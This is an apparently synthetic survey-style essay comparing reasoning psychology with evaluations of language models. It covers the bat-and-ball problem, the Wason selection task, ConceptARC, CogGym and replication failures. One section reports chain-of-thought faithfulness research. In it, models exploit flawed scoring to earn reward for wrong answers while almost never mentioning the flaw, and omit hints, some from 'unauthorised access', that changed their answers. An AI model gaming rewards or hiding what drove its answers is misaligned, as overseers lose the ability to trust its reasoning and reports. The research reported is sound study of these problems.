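| Same arithmetic, little temptation | A kettle and two identical mugs cost $47 in total. The kettle costs $31. How much is one mug? | $8 | None intended |

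The no-conflict item requires one subtraction. The other two require the same subtraction and then halving the result, but the problem with two mugs makes it clear why. Some people might still stop at $16, so the researcher should first check that few do.

Suppose a model answers many sets like this, once with no reasoning steps allowed and once with many allowed. These invented results show two ways the experiment might turn out.

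| Item | Outcome A: no steps | Outcome A: with steps | Outcome B: no steps | Outcome B: with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45% | 95% | 45% | 95% |
| No conflict | 98% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Same arithmetic, little temptation | 45% | 95% | 90% | 97% |

The first two items alone would not distinguish the outcomes. In both, steps add 50 points on conflict items and one point on no-conflict items, as they would if deliberation were overcoming intuition. In outcome A, steps help just as much when there is little temptation. The model has trouble doing two operations without them, so the result shows only that more computation helps. Outcome B supports a dual-process reading, because the model can do the arithmetic without steps and fails mainly when a tempting answer is available. If temptation explains these failures, the wrong answers to the conflict items should be mostly $16, not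 spread over many different amounts.

A model might also score 98 per cent on everything without writing out steps, as leading models may well do on problems this easy. The researcher would then need harder problems with equally tempting answers to avoid a ceiling effect. Another model might keep giving the tempting answer however much it wrote, like the people whom Meyer and Frederick could not persuade. Their method of shrinking the price difference would be a good additional test. It makes the wrong answer less tempting without changing the equation, so accuracy without steps should rise if the tempting answer is causing the errors.

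Intermediate budgets would show when the answer changes. The researcher could let the model start a chain of thought, cut it off after 0, 50, 200 or 1,000 tokens, and ask for an answer each time. This is close to the two-response design, but it doesn't require the model to give a first answer that it then reads and might defend. If correction is common, the model should often give $16 at the first cut-off and $8 at a later one. If the model already gets most of the problems it eventually solves right at 0 tokens, correction is rare, as Bago and De Neys found in people. Each problem needs many runs at each budget. The model's written explanation of the change is weaker evidence, because it may not match the process that produced the answer.

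Another control would replace the chain of thought with the same number of meaningless tokens, such as dots. If the model improved as much with dots, the additional passes through the network would be enough to explain the benefit. If it improved only with real steps, their content would matter. Combined with outcome B, either result would show what the model needs to overcome a tempting answer, but not that the steps are deliberate in the psychological sense.

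Even the clearest version of outcome B could come from a single process. A tempting answer might be ahead early on, and the correct one might overtake it as the same kind of calculation continues. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people, and De Neys treats his argument as separate from the question of whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. For an open-weight model, a researcher could go further by looking for a component that the model needs for correcting tempting answers but not for giving immediate ones. Disabling that component should remove the benefit of a larger budget on conflict items. Accuracy without steps should not change, and the problems with two mugs should stay as easy as before.

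## Explanations given by people and by models

Psychologists who study reasoning can easily ask people how they solved a problem, but they treat the answers cautiously because people can give good reasons for a choice that had a different cause. They put more trust in what people say while working on the problem. A reasoning model's chain of thought also comes before its answer, but it often leaves out information that changed the answer.

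### Reasons fitted to a choice

In 1975, Wason and Evans gave people selection tasks with rules of the forms "if A, then 3" and "if A, then not 3", and asked them to justify their choices. Lucas (2007) reports in *Relevance and Rationalisation in the Wason Selection Task* that people tended to choose the A and the 3 cards for both rules, as matching bias predicts, but gave different reasons. They talked about proving the rule false when it contained "not", in which case the A and the 3 are the correct cards, and about proving it true when it didn't.

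Anyone who read only the first kind of explanation would think the person understood falsification. An earlier study by Goodwin and Wason had also suggested this, because participants who chose the correct cards wrote about falsifying the rule. But if that understanding had guided people's choices, they should have chosen differently once the "not" was removed. Wason and Evans concluded that an unconscious tendency to match determined the choice and that people then found a reason for it. This was an early form of dual-process theory.

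The reasons were sensible, because an A with a 3 on its back would disprove the rule "if A, then not 3". But a true statement about what a card could show is not necessarily the reason someone picked it.

In 1976, Evans and Wason told separate groups that different solutions to a reasoning problem were correct and asked each group to justify the one it had received. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they were given, even when it was wrong, and were generally very confident in those reasons. The reasons can't have led them to the solution, because the experimenters had supplied it. This shows that a fluent, confident explanation is weak evidence of how someone reached an answer. It doesn't prove that people also invent the reasons for their own choices, and participants had good reason to look for a justification, since an experimenter had told them the answer was right.

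### Thinking aloud

Nisbett and Wilson challenged self-reports more broadly in 1977, arguing that people are unaware of the processes that determine their behaviour. They described experiments in which participants showed no awareness of what had changed their attitudes. Ericsson and Simon replied from 1980 onwards that the value of a self-report depends on when and how the researcher asks for it.

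In Ericsson and Simon's theory, people can report what is currently in short-term memory. That includes the results of mental processes, such as a number just calculated or a card just noticed, but not the processes themselves. Saying words already in mind does not affect people's thinking, and putting an image into words slows it a little without changing its course. Explaining a thought does change its course, because it makes people look for connections and information they would not otherwise have needed. Ericsson and Simon therefore recommend that researchers ask people to speak during the task without explaining themselves, and that the researchers infer the process.

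Few studies of the selection task had followed this advice. In some, participants gave their reasons afterwards, and Stenning and van Lambalgen's interviews were closer to tutorials. Evans had asked people to think aloud in 1995, but with only three to five people in each condition. Lucas and her supervisor, Linden Ball, published a larger study in 2005. Lucas's thesis reports two think-aloud experiments of the same design, each with 30 students.

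The students solved four abstract problems, with "not" in neither half of the rule, one half or both. Lucas counted how often they mentioned the front of each card and what might be on its back. She left out what they said while announcing their final choices, since that would have inflated the count for the chosen cards. Students named only the cards they would turn in the first experiment, but had to decide "yes" or "no" for every card in the second. The table gives the average number of mentions per card.

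| Experiment | Front, chosen cards | Front, rejected cards | Back, chosen cards | Back, rejected cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the cards to turn | 1.52 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Decide on every card | 1.33 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

Students talked more about the cards they chose than about the ones they didn't, especially about the backs. When they imagined what was on the back, they nearly always mentioned the letter or number in the rule, either on its own (64 per cent of mentions in the first experiment) or with a "not" (35 per cent). Lucas concludes that students choose cards by matching, and that thinking about the backs mostly serves to justify turning them over.

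The counts also fit the opposite order of events: students may have chosen a card because they had thought about its back. Some of Lucas's figures suggest that thinking did affect the choice. In the first experiment, about 88 per cent of students chose the card showing the letter in the rule when the rule began "if A", but only 45 per cent did when it began "if not A". They mentioned the back of that card nearly as often in the second case (0.7 times on average, against 1.0), so many of them evidently considered the card and then rejected it. Attention differed much less than choices did, though Evans could answer that the word "if" draws attention to cards that make the first half of the rule true.

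Eye movements are useful here because they don't depend on speech. In another of Lucas's experiments, people looked for an average of 2.55 seconds at the cards they chose and 2.20 seconds at the cards they rejected. She takes the small difference to mean that people justify their choices very quickly, but they also looked at the rejected cards for quite a long time. *Do people reason on the Wason selection task?*, a reanalysis of earlier eye-tracking data from Ball, Lucas and two colleagues, found that people inspected the cards favoured by matching for roughly equal times but chose them at very different rates. Matching may therefore determine which cards people consider, while some reasoning still determines which of those they turn.

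Thinking aloud gives good evidence of what people attended to. But if matching happens before people consciously attend to a card, as Evans believes, they will not report the matching even if they are completely honest.

### Hints that change a model's answer

A chain of thought is more like thinking aloud than like a later justification, because the model produces it before the answer and can use it to reach the answer. But a person thinking aloud reports the contents of a memory that exists whether or not they speak, while a model's text is itself the memory that carries results from one step to the next. The model also does a lot of calculation inside the network for every word, and none of that has to appear in the text. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, which encourages useful steps but not necessarily a complete account of the reasoning.

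Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. They can't observe this directly, so they change something that affects the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model chose A only when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

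On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. When the hint was an answer that the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, the figures were 41 and 19 per cent respectively. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving out the hint to save space. The researchers also trained models in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

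These omissions resemble the ones Nisbett and Wilson described in people. The method is stronger than Wason and Evans's because the experimenters know what changed the answer and don't have to infer it from a theory of matching. But it tests only whether the text is complete. The steps that appear may still have contributed to the answer, just as a person swayed by a professor's opinion may also have checked the argument. Both models are well over a year old, and the percentages may be quite different for the leading models of late 2026.

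### Problems that need written steps

A model can easily use a hint that gives away the answer without writing anything about it. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished chains of thought that rationalise an answer from those that do the computation needed to find it, and argued that a model can't easily leave out that computation. The evaluation group METR tested a similar idea that year by replacing simple hints with clues that took several steps to decode. When models used these clues, their written reasoning almost always showed the decoding.

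Chen and colleagues had found that chains of thought were less faithful on a harder set of questions, which seems to contradict this. But the hints were just as easy to use on the hard questions as on the easy ones. Faithfulness should depend on whether the model needs written steps to use the information, not on how difficult the question is.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason why some problems need written steps. They describe reasoning as a search through a series of states. Each step depends on the result of the one before,

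s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

where x is the problem, and the search stops when the current state meets some condition. Neither the choice of steps nor their number is fixed in advance. A single pass through a model's layers allows only a limited number of these steps. By writing down each result and reading it back, the model can continue for as long as the problem requires.

The argument shows that long searches need some intermediate text, but not that the text is a full or even readable account of the search. Nwadike and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure faithfulness rather than assume it. They also want a separate measure of whether each step is correct, since a model could write a flawless proof that had no influence on its answer.

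Most classic tasks from reasoning psychology are short, so a strong model may solve them without written steps. Any explanation it writes before answering could then be a rationalisation. Chains of thought are therefore likely to be least informative on the problems psychologists know best. A researcher can test whether a model needed its chain of thought by cutting it short or inserting a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the steps.

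### Stated rules in ConceptARC

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), from Melanie Mitchell's group, compared the rules that people and models gave for their answers to grid puzzles. They tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 480 puzzles in ConceptARC. The researchers sorted the stated rules by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong. Four of them independently classified 192 rules, and pairs agreed 85 per cent of the time on average.

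The next table shows results for models that received the grids as numbers and could run Python programs. The human data come from an earlier study in which people saw coloured images. The last four columns divide up the correct grids.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
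| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occurred least often and take the one with the second-smallest code number. This rule fitted the examples and produced the right grid, but would fail on many other rows.

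In the usual comparison, models state the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time and people about 90 per cent. This leaves out human rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. Without them, the human figure is 91.1 per cent. If none of them were the intended rule, it would be 74 per cent, no better than the models'. That is unlikely, but the size of the gap is less certain than the usual comparison makes it seem. The difference in unintended rules is more certain for o3 and Gemini, which stated them about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people. However, people might also have used number patterns if they had seen numbers.

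Stated rules are most useful when they lead to a different conclusion from the accuracy scores. o3 got 20 percentage points more grids right than Claude, but both stated the intended rule for about 57 per cent of the puzzles, counting puzzles where the grid was wrong. Claude more often found the rule but failed to produce the correct grid. When given images instead of numbers, Gemini got only 5.8 per cent of grids right but stated the intended rule for 23.5 per cent of the puzzles. Many of its failures came from misreading the image, such as getting the grid size wrong.

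All this assumes that the models used the rules they stated. As evidence that they did, Beger and colleagues report that the stated rule matched the model's own grid in more than 90 per cent of cases, whether or not the grid was correct. But a rule made up to fit a finished grid would match it too, just as the reasons that Wason and Evans collected fitted the cards people had already chosen. The models stated their rules in their answers, not in their chains of thought, so they could have settled on a grid before stating a rule. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* calls stated rules "only a first approximation" to an explanation of the answer.

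A single rule is also weak evidence of how a model usually approaches a puzzle. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55 per cent of cases.

### Testing a stated rule on new grids

More test grids for each puzzle would help show whether a model has found a general rule. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates such puzzles and used it to make 1,600 new ones with ten test grids each. They tested a different set of models, all open-weight. The best, Qwen3.5 27B, got 63 per cent of individual grids right, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

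That drop suggests that the models often used rules that worked only for some grids, but occasional mistakes in applying the right rules could also produce it. A model that used the right rule for 70 per cent of the puzzles, but made a mistake in applying it on one grid in ten, would get 63 per cent of grids right and all ten right for about 25 per cent of puzzles.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations, which don't depend on what a model writes about itself. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, had similar representations even when their rules differed. Representations of puzzles about the same concept, such as inside and outside, clustered much less clearly. This suggests that the models form some general categories, though not mainly the ones the puzzles were designed around. The analysis doesn't show which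 rule a model used for a particular puzzle.

A more direct test would compare the stated rule with new answers. After a model has written its chain of thought, a researcher could copy the conversation, ask for the rule in one copy and have the model solve ten more grids in the other. The stated rule wouldn't appear in the second copy, so the model couldn't follow it there. If Claude was choosing the second-smallest of the rarest colour codes, its answers in the second copy should contain the mistakes this rule predicts on rows where the rule picks a colour other than the middle one. Random slips would be scattered over other colours, and a rule invented to justify one grid would predict the answers to the new grids poorly.

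## Comparing models with people fairly

In the ConceptARC study, people saw coloured grids while the models in the main comparison saw numbers, so some of the difference between their rules may come from the format. Most comparisons between people and models have some mismatch. Psychologists who study infants and animals have faced the same problem for decades, and their solutions are useful for models too. But even under equal conditions, a model may make the same mistakes as people for different reasons.

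### Competence and performance

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) uses the example of babies to show why poor performance is weak evidence that competence is missing. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore looked for a test that doesn't require hand control. They showed infants objects resting on a surface and objects floating in mid-air. The infants looked longer at the floating ones, apparently because they had expected them to fall.

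Removing an obstacle can also confirm that two minds differ. Chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees and people really do differ in language ability.

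Firestone wants comparisons with machines to be "species-fair" in the same way. His examples come from image recognition, where changes too small for people to notice can make a program label a picture of a cat as a dog. When Elsayed and colleagues first passed the pictures through a model of the human retina, they needed changes so large to fool the programs that people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog. In another case, programs labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". The programs had to pick from a fixed list of labels, and people who had to do the same chose the same labels more often than chance.

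One difference remained after Firestone's checks. Networks that pass information in only one direction could not learn to tell whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Firestone concluded that this difference was deep. However, in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reported that, contrary to earlier suggestions, visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback connections. A failure that persists in every fair test so far may therefore still be specific to one network design or training method.

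Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, complain that researchers who study language models readily suspect that a model succeeded without competence, but seldom ask whether a failure had a superficial cause. A model can fail because the task makes an extra demand, such as the counting that scrambled alphabets require, or because the model does too little computation. One experimental model can repeat its internal calculation before it produces a word. Asked to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct "glow sticks" after more. Processes inside a network can also interfere with each other. Small networks that had developed a general method for a kind of addition still got new sums wrong until further training removed the answers they had memorised.

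Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, give the well-known example of models miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model receives the word as a few tokens rather than ten letters, so its mistake resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning.

Explanations of this kind need tests of their own, because a researcher can find an excuse for almost any failure. If an obstacle caused the failure, the model should succeed once the obstacle is gone, as the infants did.

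### Unequal instructions and answer formats

In the sentence "The keys that the man who the dogs chase drops are old", "drops" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys", despite the words in between. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled nested sentences of this kind better than language models. But the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no introduction to the task. Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2023 with a few examples in the prompt to make up for this. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been tested on.

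The models may have learned something about nested sentences from the examples, as well as what the task was. But people may have done the same from their training, so the original result no longer shows that people are better with such sentences.

In online studies, experimenters also often discard the data of people who fail attention checks or comprehension questions, but they usually keep the answers of a model that misreads the prompt. Discarding those people's data raises the human average. The comparison can instead favour the model if people rush, as many seem to have done in the selection-task study by Lampinen and colleagues.

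The way a model has to answer also affects its score, especially if the model is small. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two methods for each ability, one more demanding than the other. For grammar, the more demanding method asked the model which of two sentences was more correct, while the less demanding one compared the probabilities it assigned to them. For problems like the bat and ball, the model either had to write an answer or, in the less demanding version, only had to assign a higher probability to the correct answer than to the tempting one. The less demanding method generally gave better results, and its advantage tended to shrink as models grew. This link with size was statistically significant for grammar, analogies and word prediction, but not for the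 bat-and-ball problems.

Part of the advantage may come from guessing. A model that guesses at random will rank the correct answer above the tempting one about half the time, but will almost never write the correct answer. The smallest models ranked the correct answer slightly above the tempting one, but ranked some other wrong answer far above both. The grammar results are better evidence that a demanding question can hide a small model's competence, because guessing would score 50 per cent with either method.

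A less demanding method does not always make a comparison with people fairer. The probabilities a model assigns to sentences are a good way to find out whether it distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But if people had to read a question and answer it, a model that doesn't have to do so has an advantage.

Some tests of "human-like" reasoning compare models only with an answer key, not with people. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave items from nine such tests to 117 people. On average, people agreed with the key 69.7 per cent of the time. In a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45 per cent of the time, less than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They answered on sliders instead of choosing one option, which may have affected these figures. Still, a model with a perfect score on such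 a test would differ from most people. Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability.

### Runs and participants

Suppose that 60 of 100 people solve a problem, and one model solves it in 60 of 100 runs. The human average estimates how common success is in the population the people came from, while the model's average estimates how likely that model is to succeed with that prompt.

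A second problem of the same kind shows the difference. If the same 60 people solve it because people differ in ability, 60 per cent of people solve both problems. If the model has the same independent 60 per cent chance on every run, it solves both in only 36 per cent of pairs of runs.

People also differ in what they know, how they understand the instructions and how hard they try. They get tired, whereas researchers can repeat trials with an algorithm without worrying about fatigue, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out. Between runs of one model with a fixed prompt, usually only the random choice of words varies. A thousand runs would estimate the model's success rate to within about three percentage points, but would not show how that rate would change with another model or another wording of the problem. A researcher who treats these runs as a thousand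 participants will find significant differences that apply only to that model and prompt.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, measured how much models' answers vary between repeated runs. On each item, GPT-5.2's answers varied 72 per cent as much as people's, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38 per cent, Gemma 4's 14 per cent and Claude Opus's 10 per cent. More runs don't solve the problem, as one Gemma model's match with average human answers stayed practically the same when the number of runs rose from 5 to 50.

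When asked to predict how a group of people would respond, Gemini 3.1 Pro came much closer to the real spread of answers than it did when it answered the questions itself over repeated runs. But these predictions show what the model knows about people rather than how it would answer.

Researchers can also test many models and treat each as one participant, but models share much of their training text. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match people well or badly on the same experiments. Fifty models therefore provide less independent evidence than fifty people.

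### CogGym: 258 experiments with shared instructions

Wu and colleagues built CogGym to make such comparisons easier to match and repeat. It contains 258 experiments from 100 papers, mostly about everyday judgments such as what someone believes, who is to blame for an accident or what a speaker meant. The researchers tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, with ten runs per trial.

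Each experiment has a specification, which is a set of files in a standard format containing the instructions, materials, questions and human data. Software turns this specification into a web page for people and a prompt for models, so both get the same wording. AI agents draft the specification from the original materials, and researchers correct it, which takes about an hour per experiment. Models still get only the instructions and a single trial in each prompt, whereas people work through a series of trials and can adjust how they use a rating scale.

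The main measure is R², the squared correlation between average human answers and average model answers across the items of an experiment. For multiple-choice questions, the share choosing each option replaces the average. R² is 1 if the two sets of averages fall on a straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. R² can be 1 even when the answers differ. If people's average ratings of three items are 20, 50 and 80, and a model's are 50, 60 and 70, R² is 1 even though the model uses much less of the scale. Squaring also hides the direction of the relationship, so a model with ratings of 70, 60 and 50 would also have an R² of 1.

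A second measure, divergence, compares the whole distribution of answers, using the models' predictions of how people would respond. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1.

People's averages contain some chance variation, so the researchers needed to know how well human data agree with themselves. They split the participants in each experiment into random halves 100 times and correlated the halves' averages. Half a group gives noisier averages than a whole one, so they corrected the correlation r upwards with the Spearman–Brown formula:

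corrected r = 2r / (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.93, for example, the corrected value is 0.96, and squaring it gives an R² of 0.93.

| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², Gemini 3.1 Pro, all experiments | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| R², Gemini 3.1 Pro, experiments with enough individual data | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| R², human split-half reliability | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| R², random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
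| Divergence, best model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Divergence, two halves of the human sample | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest R² of any model across all text, image and video experiments. The human reliability figures come only from experiments with enough individual answers, so the second row is the fairer comparison. Using that row changes R² little for text but nearly halves it for video.

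Larger models matched people better. Among open-weight models of the same size, newer ones matched people no better on text or images, and slightly better on video. Overall, the match with people improved much more slowly than scores in mathematics and programming.

Wu and colleagues doubt that better reasoning explains why models match people poorly, since most of the questions have no correct answer. In the 11 experiments that report accuracy, people averaged 79 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73 per cent. That is too few experiments to show that the two are equally accurate, but the results give no sign that the model was generally better.

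One of the clearest disagreements between people and models involves a program that has produced the numbers 15, 39 and 35. Only 11 people were asked whether it was likely to produce 41, and two of them (18 per cent) thought it was. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in every run because all the numbers are odd. People seem to have also considered how close the numbers were. Neither answer is a mistake.

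To check whether the old data or the conversion explained the gap, the researchers ran 15 of the experiments again with 521 new participants. The new averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So the gap is real in these experiments, but smaller than a comparison with split-half reliability suggests, because new participants on a new website also differ somewhat from the original ones. In three of the 15 experiments, the model matched the original data slightly better than the new participants did.

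The models' training data may also include the published studies. Gemini 3.1 Pro could name the exact title of the paper for 29 of 175 experiments from the materials alone. It didn't match people significantly better on experiments whose paper titles it came closer to naming. But like other tests of recall, this check can't rule out contamination.

CogGym leaves out much of what psychologists use to study reasoning. It records no response times and can't yet run experiments in which one answer determines the next question. Its main results show how well models match people's judgments across items. They don't show separately whether each experimental change affects models as it affects people, though many of the original experiments were designed to measure the effects of such changes. A model could get a high R² by ranking the items roughly as people do and still miss the one contrast that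 an experiment was about.

### What a shared error shows

When a model makes a typical human mistake, it may have reached the answer by a process similar to a person's, or it may have learned from human text which conclusions people usually draw, including wrong ones. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied such mistakes with new problems and used a theory of human reasoning to predict them.

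According to the erotetic theory (from the Greek for "question"), people treat a set of alternatives as a question and new information as a clue to the answer. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because the alternative about John could be true while Sally also has a king. But the king matches the first alternative, so people tend to drop the second. In an earlier experiment, 60 per cent said that Mary must have an ace.

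Richardson and colleagues used a program to generate 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy. They set the problems in imaginary situations, such as an alchemist studying "cosmic dust", and asked 38 models what followed, if anything. On average, 40.6 per cent of a model's answers were logically correct. Models that users rated more highly in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, were no more accurate, but their errors were more likely to be the ones the theory predicts.

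The correlation was 0.36, so the rating accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation between models. The rating was not significantly related to the share of all answers that were predicted fallacies. The newest models in the study date from early 2025. The study did not test people on these problems, so "human-like" here means "as the theory predicts".

According to the theory, new information eliminates alternatives that a person already has in mind, so reversing the premises often prevents the fallacy. Reversing them significantly reduced fallacies in 27 of the 38 models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, half of the fallacies became correct answers, although some of those answers might have changed on a second run even with the premises in their original order.

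The problems were new, so the models can't simply have copied these mistakes. If they were imitating people, they must have learned a general habit of choosing the alternative that a new fact matches. But a model that applies such a habit to new problems is doing roughly what the theory says people do. The two explanations then differ mainly in how they say the model came to behave this way. Grzankowski and colleagues likewise argue that explaining where a model's behaviour came from doesn't by itself show that the model lacks a mental capacity.

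A similar answer can also come from a different process. Ying and colleagues point out that a system may reach human-like judgments through entirely non-human representations. People and models may also agree because they understand the words in the same way. Someone who takes the card problem to list every card that matters has good reason to conclude that Mary has an ace, because the alternative about John doesn't include a king. In that case, the shared answer would come from an ordinary habit of conversation and would be weak evidence about reasoning.

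Richardson and colleagues make no claim about the underlying process, but they suggest that stronger models may have learned from more human reasoning that contains fallacies, or that later training with human feedback may have made models' reasoning more alike.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

The most direct test of imitation would be to train two small models on artificial texts that are identical except that one contains the fallacy and the other always has the correct conclusion in its place. If both models made the mistake on new problems, imitation couldn't be the cause. If only the first did, imitation would be enough to produce the mistake, though large models might have acquired it another way.

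An easier test uses limits that people have and models lack. If people stop making an error when they can reread the premises, the error probably comes from forgetting. A model has the whole problem in its prompt, so if it makes the same error on a short problem, it is more likely to have learned the error from people.

CogGym tells each model that it is a participant in an experiment, which may make it more likely to answer as a person would. A researcher could test this by asking for the correct answer in one condition and the most common human answer in another. If the fallacy appeared only in the second condition, the model could predict the human error but avoid it when asked for the correct answer. If it appeared in both, the model could still be imitating people, but the error would not depend on being asked for a human answer.

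To test for a process like the one in the theory, researchers would have to look inside the model. If the model has such a process, its representation of the alternative about John should weaken after it reads that Sally has a king. Strengthening that representation should remove the fallacy in the card problem and in new problems about alchemy or animals, while an equally large change elsewhere in the network should have little effect. These results would support the claim that people and the model share a process at the level the theory describes, even if the model learned it by imitating people.

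## Which findings of reasoning psychology failed to replicate

Comparing a model with people is only useful if the human result is real. Over the past fifteen years, psychologists have repeated many published experiments, usually with more participants, and have often failed to find the original effect. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three journals. Of the original studies, 97 per cent had statistically significant results, compared with 36 per cent of the replications. Effects in the replications were, on average, half as large as in the originals.

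That project covered many areas of psychology, so its figures don't measure how often research on reasoning replicates. The well-known reasoning errors have mostly replicated. The failures mainly involve techniques meant to make people think harder.

### Errors and judgments that hold up

More than a hundred experiments leave little doubt that few people solve the abstract selection task. The finding that people have difficulty with the bat-and-ball problem is similarly dependable. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled 17 experiments with 7,367 people, about two in five of whom solved it. The rate varied from about 10 per cent at Georgia Southern University to about 80 per cent in some groups at Yale, so whether a model's score looks good or bad depends on which people it is compared with.

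People who get such problems wrong also tend to give the tempting wrong answer. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*, Isler and Yilmaz (2022) used a five-question multiple-choice test made up of the three Cognitive Reflection Test problems, a syllogism and a version of the Linda problem. People in the control groups averaged 2.24 correct answers, 2.53 tempting wrong answers and 0.23 other wrong answers, although the syllogism and the Linda problem offered no other wrong answer.

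*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tried to replicate 28 findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, and found a significant effect in the original direction for 15. The table shows seven of the 28 findings. The effect sizes come from *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023), which gave some of the same studies to a language model. They are in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A negative number means that the effect was in the opposite direction to the original.

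| Finding | Original | Many Labs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People judge a harmful side effect more intentional than a helpful one | 1.45 | 1.75 |
| People accept diverting a runaway trolley to save five lives at the cost of one, but not pushing a man in front of it | 2.50 | 1.35 |
| People who would pay a traffic fine expect more others to pay than people who would go to court do | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| An expensive scarf seems a more generous gift than a cheap coat that costs more | 0.69 | 0.78 |
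| Students think the teacher is more likely to call on them if they are unprepared | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| People choose a film star's kiss over $50 more often when either prize is unlikely | 0.74 | −0.08 |
| A parent with extreme traits is more likely than an average one both to win custody and to be denied it | 0.35 | −0.13 |

A classic framing effect also replicated. People are more willing to travel 20 minutes for a discount on a cheap item than for the same discount on an expensive one. The odds of travelling were about five times as high for the cheap item in the original study and twice as high in the replication.

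### The hard-to-read font

In 2007, Adam Alter and three colleagues gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to 40 Princeton students, half of them in a font that was hard to read. The students given the hard-to-read font averaged 2.45 correct answers out of three, and the others averaged 1.90. Alter and his colleagues suggested that when a problem is hard to read, people assume it is hard to solve and therefore think more carefully. The result soon appeared in at least three bestsellers, including Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

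Meyer and colleagues combined the original data with three published replications and 13 new ones. Only the original experiment found a significant benefit from the hard-to-read font. Across all 17 experiments, the 3,657 people who read the normal font averaged 1.43 correct answers, and the 3,710 who read the hard-to-read font averaged 1.42. The data are consistent with an effect anywhere from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more. About 70 per cent of participants came from a single online study, but the researchers still found no effect when they gave all 17 experiments equal weight.

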